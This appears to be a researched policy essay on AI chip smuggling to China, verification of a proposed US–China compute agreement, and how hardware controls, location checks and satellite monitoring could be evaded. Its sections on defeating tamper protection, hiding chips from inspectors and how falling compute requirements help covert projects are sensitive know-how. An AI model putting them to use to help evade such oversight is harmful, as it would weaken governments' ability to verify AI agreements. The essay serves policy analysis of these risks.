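Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the larger, the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. They allege that most of the servers went to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. American export officials had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public, so the authorities may know of other cases missing from the list.

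The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that *The New York Times* and Bloomberg have described as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South East Asia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's count of the company's equipment was about 86,000. Epoch AI says the missing 50,000 may have been diverted, but that possibly none of them went to China. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traces Megaspeed's owners and finds that some may have ties to China.

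Smaller US prosecutions involving Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor together add about 3,500 H100e. The Hao Global figure of 1,776 H100s is more reliable than most on the list because it comes from a plea deal.

Trade statistics suggest a flow of servers from Malaysia to China that no single prosecution explains. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of these may be the same chips as in the prosecutions. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, for instance when goods travel through a third country and the two sides record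 the journey differently.

Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS searched trade data from 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which is 0.4% of the gap that Juniewicz found for Malaysia alone. According to Chinese government records, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Kondi counted only chips named in the documents and considers the totals almost certainly too low.

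Customs officers have intercepted some shipments. The Straits Times (2026), in *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m*, reports that officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026. The value in the headline is in Singapore dollars. *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the Malaysian authorities intercepted another shipment in October. At the Super Micro price, that shipment would contain about 700 H100e.

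Other chips were discovered only after they had arrived. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed sending a server to Malaysia that was later found in Shanghai. A finished AI model can also contain evidence of the chips its developer used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips, a recent and restricted Nvidia generation, in Chinese models. Such traces alone would not show whether the chips were in China or a Chinese company had rented them abroad.

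### Chips rented abroad

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet, because American rules generally allowed this until recently. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rules, saying it aimed to stop anyone from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments (BIS 2026).

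The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need a licence to sell the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. The US commerce secretary judged that these five countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain licences.

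Because of this rule, counting the chips inside China is no longer enough to measure evasion. A forbidden customer can rent a chip and use it from another country while the chip stays where the exporter sent it, so checking its location would not reveal the breach. The rule relies on data centres to identify their customers and those customers' owners.

### What satellites and power use reveal

Anyone who acquires the chips must also house, power and cool them, and large data centres are hard to hide from above. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), examines what can be learned about two such sites from commercial satellite images.

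One is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, and an image from the day before confirms it. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from about three weeks earlier shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and later images suggest that the steel was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". The images at least allowed analysts to check the company's account without visiting the site.

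An image of the same land from May 2024, before anyone had announced a data centre there, would have been little help in finding the project. It shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units near a housing development.

The second case study is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that the American developer xAI built for about 200,000 chips. Analysts identified three electrical substations in satellite images. They inferred a capacity of about 150 megawatts from the size of the third, which matched what the local utility said it would supply. Estimates based on cooling equipment were much less precise. Epoch AI's method gave 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300. If an H100 chip needs about 1.2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that range is enough for 170,000 to 420,000 H100s. Inspectors relying on satellite images alone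 could therefore miss many extra chips at a known site.

Aerial photographs did expose a different kind of breach at Colossus. In April 2025 they showed 35 gas turbines, although the permits on offer covered only 15. A hired aeroplane took the pictures, but FAS thinks satellite images would also have revealed the turbines. After public complaints xAI began to remove the surplus, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The analysts could recognise the breach because they could compare the pictures with a permit, much as treaty inspectors would compare them with a declaration.

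Satellites can photograph sites in China just as easily. FAS identified the main hall of Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei in an image from November 2024, though analysts already knew where the site was.

FAS is much less confident about finding unknown sites. It studied mainly data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and 50 megawatts would run about 40,000 H100s. Smaller data centres can occupy ordinary commercial buildings, and analysts may be unable to tell even the largest from other industrial buildings unless they already know the location. Once a site is finished, few visible changes show what is happening inside. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI policy, argued in 2024 that analysts can learn little from satellite images about the number or type of chips. Heat-sensing satellites may help. A commercial one launched in March 2026 can distinguish features 3.5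 metres across, enough to pick out warm roofs and cooling equipment, but a hot building does not necessarily contain AI chips.

Public records would not narrow the search for a covert project very much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset of more than 500 systems covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The rest is presumably missing because its owners have published little, not because they are hiding it. A government would have to tell a covert project apart from all these unlisted systems. But governments can ask owners and electricity companies for information that independent researchers cannot get, at least on their own territory.

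### Plan A's estimate

The most specific forecast of how much a state could hide comes from the AI Futures Project. It assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before an agreement with the United States, and that the United States carries out its side of Plan A competently. The group estimates with 80% confidence that China could hold back between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

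*AI 2040* assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100e when the agreement begins in 2029. Epoch AI puts the current stock at around 20 million, a tenth of that. The median estimate for the hidden stock is 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75% of the 2029 total, but in one branch of the scenario the covert project has only 500,000, or 0.25%.

The lower figure probably accounts for detection, since the AI Futures Project describes 1.5 million as the amount before accounting for it. A larger diversion leaves more chips missing and involves more people, so a project that escapes detection is likely to be smaller than the largest one China could attempt. The group has not shown exactly how it gets from one number to the other, and its members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan. Still, 500,000 is well inside the 80% range.

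The table compares these amounts with the chips already smuggled. The power figures are calculated as if all the chips were H100s. Chips made in 2028 would need much less power for the same compute.

| Hidden stock | H100e | Share of 200 million | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Plan A's range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 240 MW |
| Plan A's branch | 500,000 | 0.25% | 600 MW |
| Smuggled to China through 2025 (median) | 660,000 | 0.33% | 790 MW |
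| Plan A's median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1,800 MW |
| High end of Plan A's range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3,360 MW |

On these assumptions, the computing capacity in Plan A's median estimate would need as much electricity as six sites the size of Colossus. It would be hard to miss if it were all in one place. If the chips were spread across many ordinary buildings, satellites would be much less useful, and investigators would have to rely on chip records, electricity data and people who knew about the project.

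The chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would make up nearly half of Plan A's median even if smuggling then stopped. If smugglers kept the 3% share of world compute that Epoch AI estimates, they would have 6 million H100e by 2029, more than twice the top of Plan A's 80% range. *Introducing Plan A* assumes the two governments would miss 1.5% of existing chips, which is slightly more pessimistic than that range but still half of Epoch AI's share.

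This does not show that Plan A is too optimistic, because smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden. Many of the buyers are probably ordinary companies that want the chips for commercial work. If China joined an agreement and meant to keep it, the government could order these companies to declare their chips. However, Plan A's range depends on the United States and China tracing most smuggled chips before the agreement starts, which neither has yet tried to do.

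### From smuggling to breaking a treaty

Commercial buyers have obtained hundreds of thousands of chips through smuggling, despite export controls. Under those controls, officials mainly checked the buyer and had little means of tracking chips after the sale. A treaty with registers and inspections would make it much harder for chips to go missing unnoticed.

Inspectors would need to check far fewer chips to detect a large shortage than a small one. Suppose they had asked to see ten of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips, chosen at random. If 50,000 were really missing, the chance of finding all ten in place would be 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. If a country had removed only 0.75% of its registered chips, inspectors would need to check about 400 to have a 95% chance of noticing that at least one was gone. The check would not show where the missing chips were, and the owner might have an innocent explanation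 for one or two.

Random checks also require access, which Daley expects wary governments to restrict. Counting chips would reveal less than inspecting what they were doing, but a rival would still learn how much computing power a country had.

The comparison with smuggling is less reassuring when a government is cheating. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI, so some sellers look for customers fairly openly and talk to reporters. Chinese customs presumably had no reason to conceal the servers from Malaysia either. A state hiding chips from its treaty partners could keep them off the market and control its own customs records. This would remove two of the best sources of evidence on smuggling, so a detection rate based on today's trade would overstate the chance of catching such a state.

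A state might not need to smuggle chips, because it could leave some of its lawfully obtained chips undeclared. China lawfully had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, and failing to declare a tenth of them would hide 120,000. American sales records would help to expose missing Nvidia chips. For chips made in China, foreign inspectors would depend on records that the Chinese government could alter, at least until inspectors were present in the factories.

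Smuggling is therefore a better guide to how much a country could hide before a treaty takes effect than after. Once inspectors were counting chips at the factory, new chips would be much harder to divert secretly. Chips made before then would remain the main problem, and their number grows every year that chips go unregistered. This supports Plan A's focus on diversion in the year before the agreement, but a government that expected a treaty might start earlier.

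### Data that would narrow the range

An audit of chips already sold could replace Epoch AI's guess about detection. Nvidia and the server makers have records of where they sent their products. Auditors could take a random sample from those records, weighted by computing power, and try to find each chip. If Epoch AI's median were right, they would expect about 30 chips in a sample of 1,000 to be missing or in China without authorisation. The low end of its range would mean about 13, and the high end more than 70. Some owners would refuse to cooperate, and auditors would have to follow up those cases separately because the refusals would probably not be random.

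Officials would need data centres' customer records to find out who was renting chips, because the audit would not show this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks, to enforce its existing policies and learn how companies get round them. It expresses hope that the government already has a credible secret estimate. If so, officials may have a better measure of the scale of evasion than any of the public studies provides.

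Governments could test Plan A's range more directly by trying to register every large cluster in one cooperative country and then checking the register against sales records, electricity use and surprise visits. The clusters it missed would give a first measure of how many chips go unregistered when most owners are willing to comply. A country trying to cheat would hide more, and the largest gap in the evidence would still be China's own chip production, which foreign auditors could measure only with access to the factories.

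## Whether controls in chips would hold against the chips' owner

A government that relies on a chip to report its location, or to stop working when its licence expires, is depending on equipment owned by the party it wants to control. The owner may keep the chip in a private building for years and can open, study or move it. Electricity companies have a mild version of this problem because their meters are in customers' houses, so they seal the meters and inspect them from time to time.

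Public assessments describe four broad ways chip controls could fail. The owner might tamper with the chip, or the chip might report a false location. A project might also use older chips that lack the controls, or chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme.

### Tampering

Some of today's chips already have security features, but Nvidia designed those in the H100 for cloud computing, where many customers share the same machines. Ansari quotes a RAND finding that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". (A GPU is the type of processor that most AI developers use.)

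Sealed enclosures and self-erasing keys are the main published safeguards. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their FlexHEG design is feasible, but they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of a 2024 workshop, consider protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, an unsolved research problem.

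The protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. Ansari thinks existing techniques could in principle stop a company that wants to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. A well-funded criminal or terrorist group could attempt some physical attacks. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is that a state might compromise an entire production run before the chips are sold.

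The cost of evasion therefore depends on whether the work has to be repeated for every chip. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. If defeating the control cost another $31,000 per chip, a project with 5,000 chips would pay an extra $155 million. If a single $10 million effort exposed a flaw that all the chips shared, the extra cost would be $2,000 per chip, or about 6% of the price.

Because no protection is perfect, Ansari recommends making chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves signs an inspector can find. This follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Tamper evidence is a more realistic aim than a chip nobody can break into, but it depends on inspections.

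Suppose a country altered 5,000 of its million registered chips, and inspectors examined 600 chips chosen at random from the million. If they could recognise 90% of the altered chips they examined, they would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. If they could recognise only half, the chance would be about 78%. These figures assume that the country lets the inspectors choose the chips and examine them properly.

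### False locations

The main safeguard against a false location is to time the chip's signed reply. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared this method with the alternatives in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. CSET judged that only timed replies and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Satellite positioning, video inspections and inventory software were among the methods that fell short on security.

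CSET's researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that timed replies always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET is less optimistic, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and warning that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

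Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to end it. He thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

The leads would be useful only if most of them were real. Suppose a system checked a million chips, found every diverted one, and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the rest. Those roughly 1,000 false alarms would be about 3% of all alarms if smugglers had diverted 30,000 chips, but more than three-quarters if they had diverted only 300. Officials would also have to decide what to do about chips that never replied, some of which would be broken or in storage.

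### Chips without the controls

Some controls could be added to chips already in use. O'Gara and colleagues say that certain mechanisms may need only a software update, and Ansari notes that the H100 already has the hardware to sign replies to location checks. But the owner would have to install the update, and a covert project would have little reason to.

Controls that need new circuitry could not be added to older chips. If governments first required them in 2029, all the chips that *AI 2040* forecasts will exist by then would lack them. Registers and inspections could cover older chips, but only those the authorities could trace.

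Chips made outside the scheme are a harder problem, especially China's own. Experts disagree about how good Chinese chips are. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas and another that China's newest chips are close to matching recent Western designs. Restrictions on chipmaking machines may slow China down, but Ansari also cites a model in which overly strict export controls speed up the development of a rival's chip industry. Compulsory controls in chips could have a similar effect if they made foreign customers prefer Chinese ones.

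Even factories in friendly countries may not know whom they are supplying. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A scheme that began at the factory would therefore have to check who ordered the chips as well as what was built into them.

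### How soon the controls could be ready

Ansari's review, published in April 2026, rated 20 mechanisms. Those rated "near-term" need engineering but no basic research. Those that need research are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to completion.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Other assessments |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Usable now | CSET: useful for following up location alerts |
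| Location checks by software | Near-term | CSET: feasible, with significant shortcomings |
| Networking limits outside the chip | Near-term | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*: possible at existing sites |
| Usage meters on the chip | Needs research | Barnett and colleagues: low readiness |
| Licences and off-switches | Needs research | O'Gara and colleagues: tamper resistance unsolved |
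| FlexHEG | Needs research | Petrie and colleagues: feasible, but strong physical security may take years |
| Networking limits built into the chip | Speculative | O'Gara and colleagues: vulnerable to advances in distributed training |

The mechanisms that would help a treaty most are mostly the least developed. Ansari repeats an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035, well after *AI 2040*'s agreement is supposed to begin. Ansari also warns that by then, advanced chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can easily regulate.

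Harack and colleagues at Oxford gave a shorter estimate, of a few years, for verification in data centres. Their estimate is shorter partly because their proposal relies largely on equipment outside the chip and doesn't depend on new chips replacing old ones.

### Devices outside the chip

Governments could leave the chips as they are and fit the data centres with network taps, power sensors and equipment that limits networking. O'Gara and colleagues say such controls could be built into network cards and switches.

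These devices would work with older chips, including those made in China. They would also be easier to replace if someone found a flaw. A site with 100,000 chips in servers of eight would need 12,500 devices if each server had one. Inspectors could take a few away for examination without depriving the owner of any chips.

The devices would still be in the owner's building, but inspectors could return to a declared site to check the seals and cables. A hidden site would have no devices. Outside devices therefore suit old chips at known sites, while controls built into new chips could in principle work wherever the chips are taken.

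Devices that monitor from outside also leave more to interpretation. Software that detects AI training has performed well where operators cooperated, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. No published study has measured how often power readings would falsely indicate AI training when chips were running other heavy computing, such as climate simulations. An agreement based on these devices would need a way to resolve false alarms before they led to accusations.

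### What chipmakers and buyers object to

Chipmakers and their allies worry that a function added for governments could also help hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could weaken systems that depend on the chips, including those of American allies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that timing a chip's response requires no back door. This is a good answer to fears of deliberate sabotage, but a new function can still contain an accidental flaw.

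Foreign buyers may be more afraid that Washington could switch off their chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, an American bill on location checks, say it rules this out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes the bill as forbidding kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring them. Apparently, a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, or another law could require it.

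Without an off-switch, a chip could report a breach but not stop it, so chip controls would lose one of their main advantages over ordinary law. Putting the switch back would revive the objection about sovereignty, which engineers can't remove. Ansari notes that the IAEA, often the model for AI verification, has no power to shut down a country's nuclear plants remotely.

A timed reply can show roughly where a chip is without revealing what its owner is computing. CSET wants a third party certified by the US Commerce Department to run the system, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. But foreign governments might not see an organisation approved by the US government as neutral. Ansari also reports a warning that oppressive officials could misuse a register of chips.

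According to Transformer, Nvidia fears losing market share if overseas customers stop trusting its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects sales to grow instead, because officials could approve more exports if they could check where the chips went. O'Gara and colleagues see the same possibility but caution that governments might need an extremely high level of confidence before relaxing existing controls. Any extra sales would therefore depend on how well the checks worked and on whether officials then approved more exports.

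Beijing also objected in July to the Chip Security Act and two related bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has little reason to welcome one-sided tracking by a rival, but its objection does not show that it would reject controls that applied equally to both countries.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, with a companion bill in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The original Senate bill would have given companies 180 days to equip exported chips with location checks (*Chip Security Act*, from the bill tracker PolicyRisk). A House committee approved a revised version in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

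The committee's version of the Chip Security Act might let a company comply without adding anything to its chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a passage that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text does not require audits to be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them.

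The requirement would apply when chips are exported or change hands abroad. It would not help a regulator check how an American company was using chips in the United States, and it would probably miss chips that were already in a foreign data centre and stayed there.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

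Nvidia has since publicly moved closer to the position of the bill's supporters. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), its chief executive told senators on 3 December that the company had deployed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling. Customers use it to monitor their chips across data centres. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". His testimony suggests that some tracking is practical, but it does not show that the tool would work against a customer determined to deceive Nvidia.

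On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill would introduce new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week.

No government appears to have published results from an official trial of location verification. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before the Commerce Department decides whether to require the one that worked best or keep the rules flexible.

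### What hardware adds, and how to test it

Hardware controls are harder to evade than law, but only in a limited sense. Under a purely legal rule, a smuggler who gets a chip across the border can use it normally. If the chip has a working control, the smuggler also needs technical skill, time and probably specialist help, and may leave evidence. This could stop many smugglers and deter companies with a reputation to lose. A state could supply these more easily, so the main benefit against a state would be a better chance of discovery.

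The control would still depend on law and inspection, partly because someone has to respond when a chip reports the wrong location or stops reporting. If the chip is in a country that refuses to admit inspectors, the inquiry may get no further than the location alert.

Independent testers could measure how much protection a control adds by trying to defeat it on finished chips, with budgets like those of a company, a criminal group and a state. They would record the cost of defeating it on the first chip and on the hundredth. If the hundredth cost almost nothing, the control would offer little protection against a large project. Inspectors would separately try to pick out the altered chips from a mix of altered and untouched ones.

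Officials could test location checks by placing chips at known sites, secretly moving some, and counting how many moves the system missed and how many false alarms it raised. The trial should include chips that are switched off or kept offline, since officials would find those hardest to judge.

Monitoring devices need a trial at a working data centre, where organisers could run undeclared jobs of different sizes alongside ordinary work. To enforce a training limit as low as MIRI's at a very large site, the devices would have to detect jobs using about 1% of the site's computing power. The organisers could publish the detection rates and costs but keep the methods secret, so that governments could judge the controls without the results helping anyone defeat them.

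## How little computing power would be enough

Such trials would show the size of the smallest hidden job that inspectors could detect. Whether a job that small is dangerous depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same AI capability with less compute. A stock of chips too small to matter this year may matter in a few years, even if its owner never adds to it.

### How fast the requirement falls

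*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The researchers placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on their scores on 38 benchmarks. They compared models that Meta had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute to see how much extra compute improves capability. When frontier models improved by more than extra compute could explain, the researchers attributed the rest to better methods and data.

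The comparison between Meta's models is the weak point. Only three families of models had enough data, with four models in each, and their estimated yearly gains were roughly 4, 5 and 20 times. Allowing for the uncertainty, the yearly gain could be anywhere from none to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the most efficiently trained models of each period, rather than the most capable, their central estimate rose to ninefold. MIRI used an older estimate of threefold for its draft treaty.

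Suppose a leading company trains a model today and a covert project has a thirtieth of the company's compute. The project can match that model once methods have become 30 times more efficient. That would take about three years if efficiency tripled each year (3³ is 27), two years if it rose sixfold each year (6² is 36), and ten months if it rose 50-fold. These figures assume that the project gets every improvement as soon as anyone makes it.

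By then the company will have built better models. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, frontier models have improved nearly twice as fast as better methods alone would allow, because companies have also kept adding compute. The covert project in the example would start about a year behind the company. When it matched the company's old model two years later, it would be two years behind. It could catch up only if the company stopped or slowed down, as a treaty would require.

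A fixed compute limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. The table shows how long 1,000 H100e, running at 40% of their peak speed, would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold gains | Training time | FLOP needed, sixfold gains | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 7.9 years | 10²⁶ | 7.9 years |
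| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 80 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 107 days | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 36 days | 7.7 × 10²² | 2 days |

MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. The computing power needed to train such a model would fall below that limit in about two and a half years if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, or in a little over four years if it improved threefold. A treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its limit or restrict the research that improves efficiency. MIRI's draft allows for both.

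### What Anthropic disclosed

Outsiders had tended to overestimate how much compute the best models need. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less compute than that. McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He thinks progress may speed up further as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much.

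In *backslashN's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Plan A relies on dangerous training needing more chips than anyone could hide, and the commenter wondered whether that was already untrue. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Together, these could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under five days. A hidden stock of that size would be more than enough for one training run like those behind most of this year's Claude models.

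Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. "Most" Claude models may not include the strongest. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that this year's new methods are about three times as efficient, in which case matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. But a limit meant to prevent superintelligence can be higher than one meant to prevent a copy of today's best model.

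Anthropic previously supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation in California. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently. IT之家 also reports that McCandlish thinks relying on the higher threshold alone left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the tenfold reduction would make up for about two years of progress, and if it grows sixfold each year, only about 15 months. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research.

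### Why Plan A expects more than a decade

Plan A predicts that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, which seems odd if hidden chips could train a model like today's in days. In one branch of its scenario, the pause takes full effect early in 2030 and a Chinese covert project succeeds around 2044. In the AI Futures Project's scenario without any agreement, superintelligence arrives in 2031. One reader asked why the covert project should need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially since the group wants all AI research made public.

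The group answers that the covert project has too little compute for research. Developers use compute to test ideas as well as to train the final model, and they have to test many ideas to find the good ones. In this branch, roughly half of the world's 200 million H100e are used for AI research, so declared research has about 200 times as much compute as the covert project, which has 500,000 H100e.

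The square-root rule in Gan's model gives a rough idea of the effect. With a 200th of the declared research compute, a covert project would work at about a 14th of the speed, so one year's work would take about 14 years. A single company with a fifth of the declared research compute would have 40 times as much as the covert project, which would need about six years to match one year of the company's work.

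Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that also counts researchers, whether human or AI. The formula assumes that software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. A project with the same labour but a 200th of the compute would therefore take about 11 years to do a year's work. With a 200th of the compute and a tenth of the labour, it would take nearly 40 years.

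These calculations leave out two things that would help the covert project. Its own AI would get better at research, and it could use other people's discoveries. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, estimates that a covert project could use 38% of the declared projects' total progress if companies publish their training code and algorithms, as the plan recommends.

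The essay assumes that half of all progress comes from compute and half from algorithms and data. Only about two-thirds of the progress from algorithms and data would leak, because some data would stay secret. The compute half would leak only through stolen models, and the author expects 90% of models to be protected from theft. About 38% of all progress would therefore leak (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.10).

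Secrecy could reduce the leaked share of progress to 7%, but by the author's estimate the wider world would then get none of the information it needs to make decisions about safety. Full publication would provide 90% of that information. A compromise, in which selected auditors see everything and pass on what matters for safety, would leak 24% of the progress and provide 40% of the safety information.

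Plan A accepts the larger leak and tries to make the leaked information less useful. Declared projects would advance mainly by adding chips, which cannot leak. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks, software designed for particular chips, and methods that work only at large scale. They would be more cautious about new model designs, which anyone can copy from a published description.

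A covert project could also use the published but banned methods that worry Forethought. Since the project would already be violating the agreement, it would not have to wait for the agreement to break down.

A reader of *Additional research for Plan A*, another essay by one of the plan's authors, pointed out that the hidden stock might be enough with much better methods. The reader put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is also the peak speed of one H100. On that estimate, 1.5 million hidden H100e would have the raw computing power of at least 1.5 million brains. Nobody knows how to use chips as efficiently as the brain uses its own computing power, and estimates of that power are uncertain. But the comparison suggests that a shortage of computing power would not stop a covert project that discovered such a method.

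The essay's author also expects covert projects to be much more worrying if Plan A begins after AI can already automate programming, because a project could then start with AI that does much of its research. The author thinks starting Plan A a year before that point looks very good, and starting earlier even better.

The group says it is very uncertain about all this. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the declared ones, or coming close enough to force them to act, at around 20%. That is at least twice the group's figure of less than 10% for a project staying hidden long enough and getting far enough to matter, though the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing. "More than a decade" is therefore best read as the expected result if the plan works, with a serious chance of a shorter time.

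### Research with a few chips

Plan A's estimate depends on research needing a lot of compute. The best evidence against this is Barnett's (2025) analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, cited by Scher, which found that about half of the innovations used in those models had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Experiments of that size use around 10²¹ FLOP in total, which no compute threshold discussed so far would cover.

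But a count of innovations does not show how much each one contributed, and the half that needed more computing power might account for most of the improvement. Both models also came from companies with big clusters, which could check whether a promising result from a small experiment held up in a full training run.

Scher contrasts Barnett's study with one by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new model design might improve efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A project with a few chips would see only the 10% improvement and might discard the idea. To see the fourfold gain, it would need a run that takes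 1,000 H100e more than nine months.

Scale dependence is less of an obstacle once someone else has done the large experiment. A covert project could read that a design works and adopt it without testing it. The project would still need a large training run to get the full benefit, but it would not have to pay for the research.

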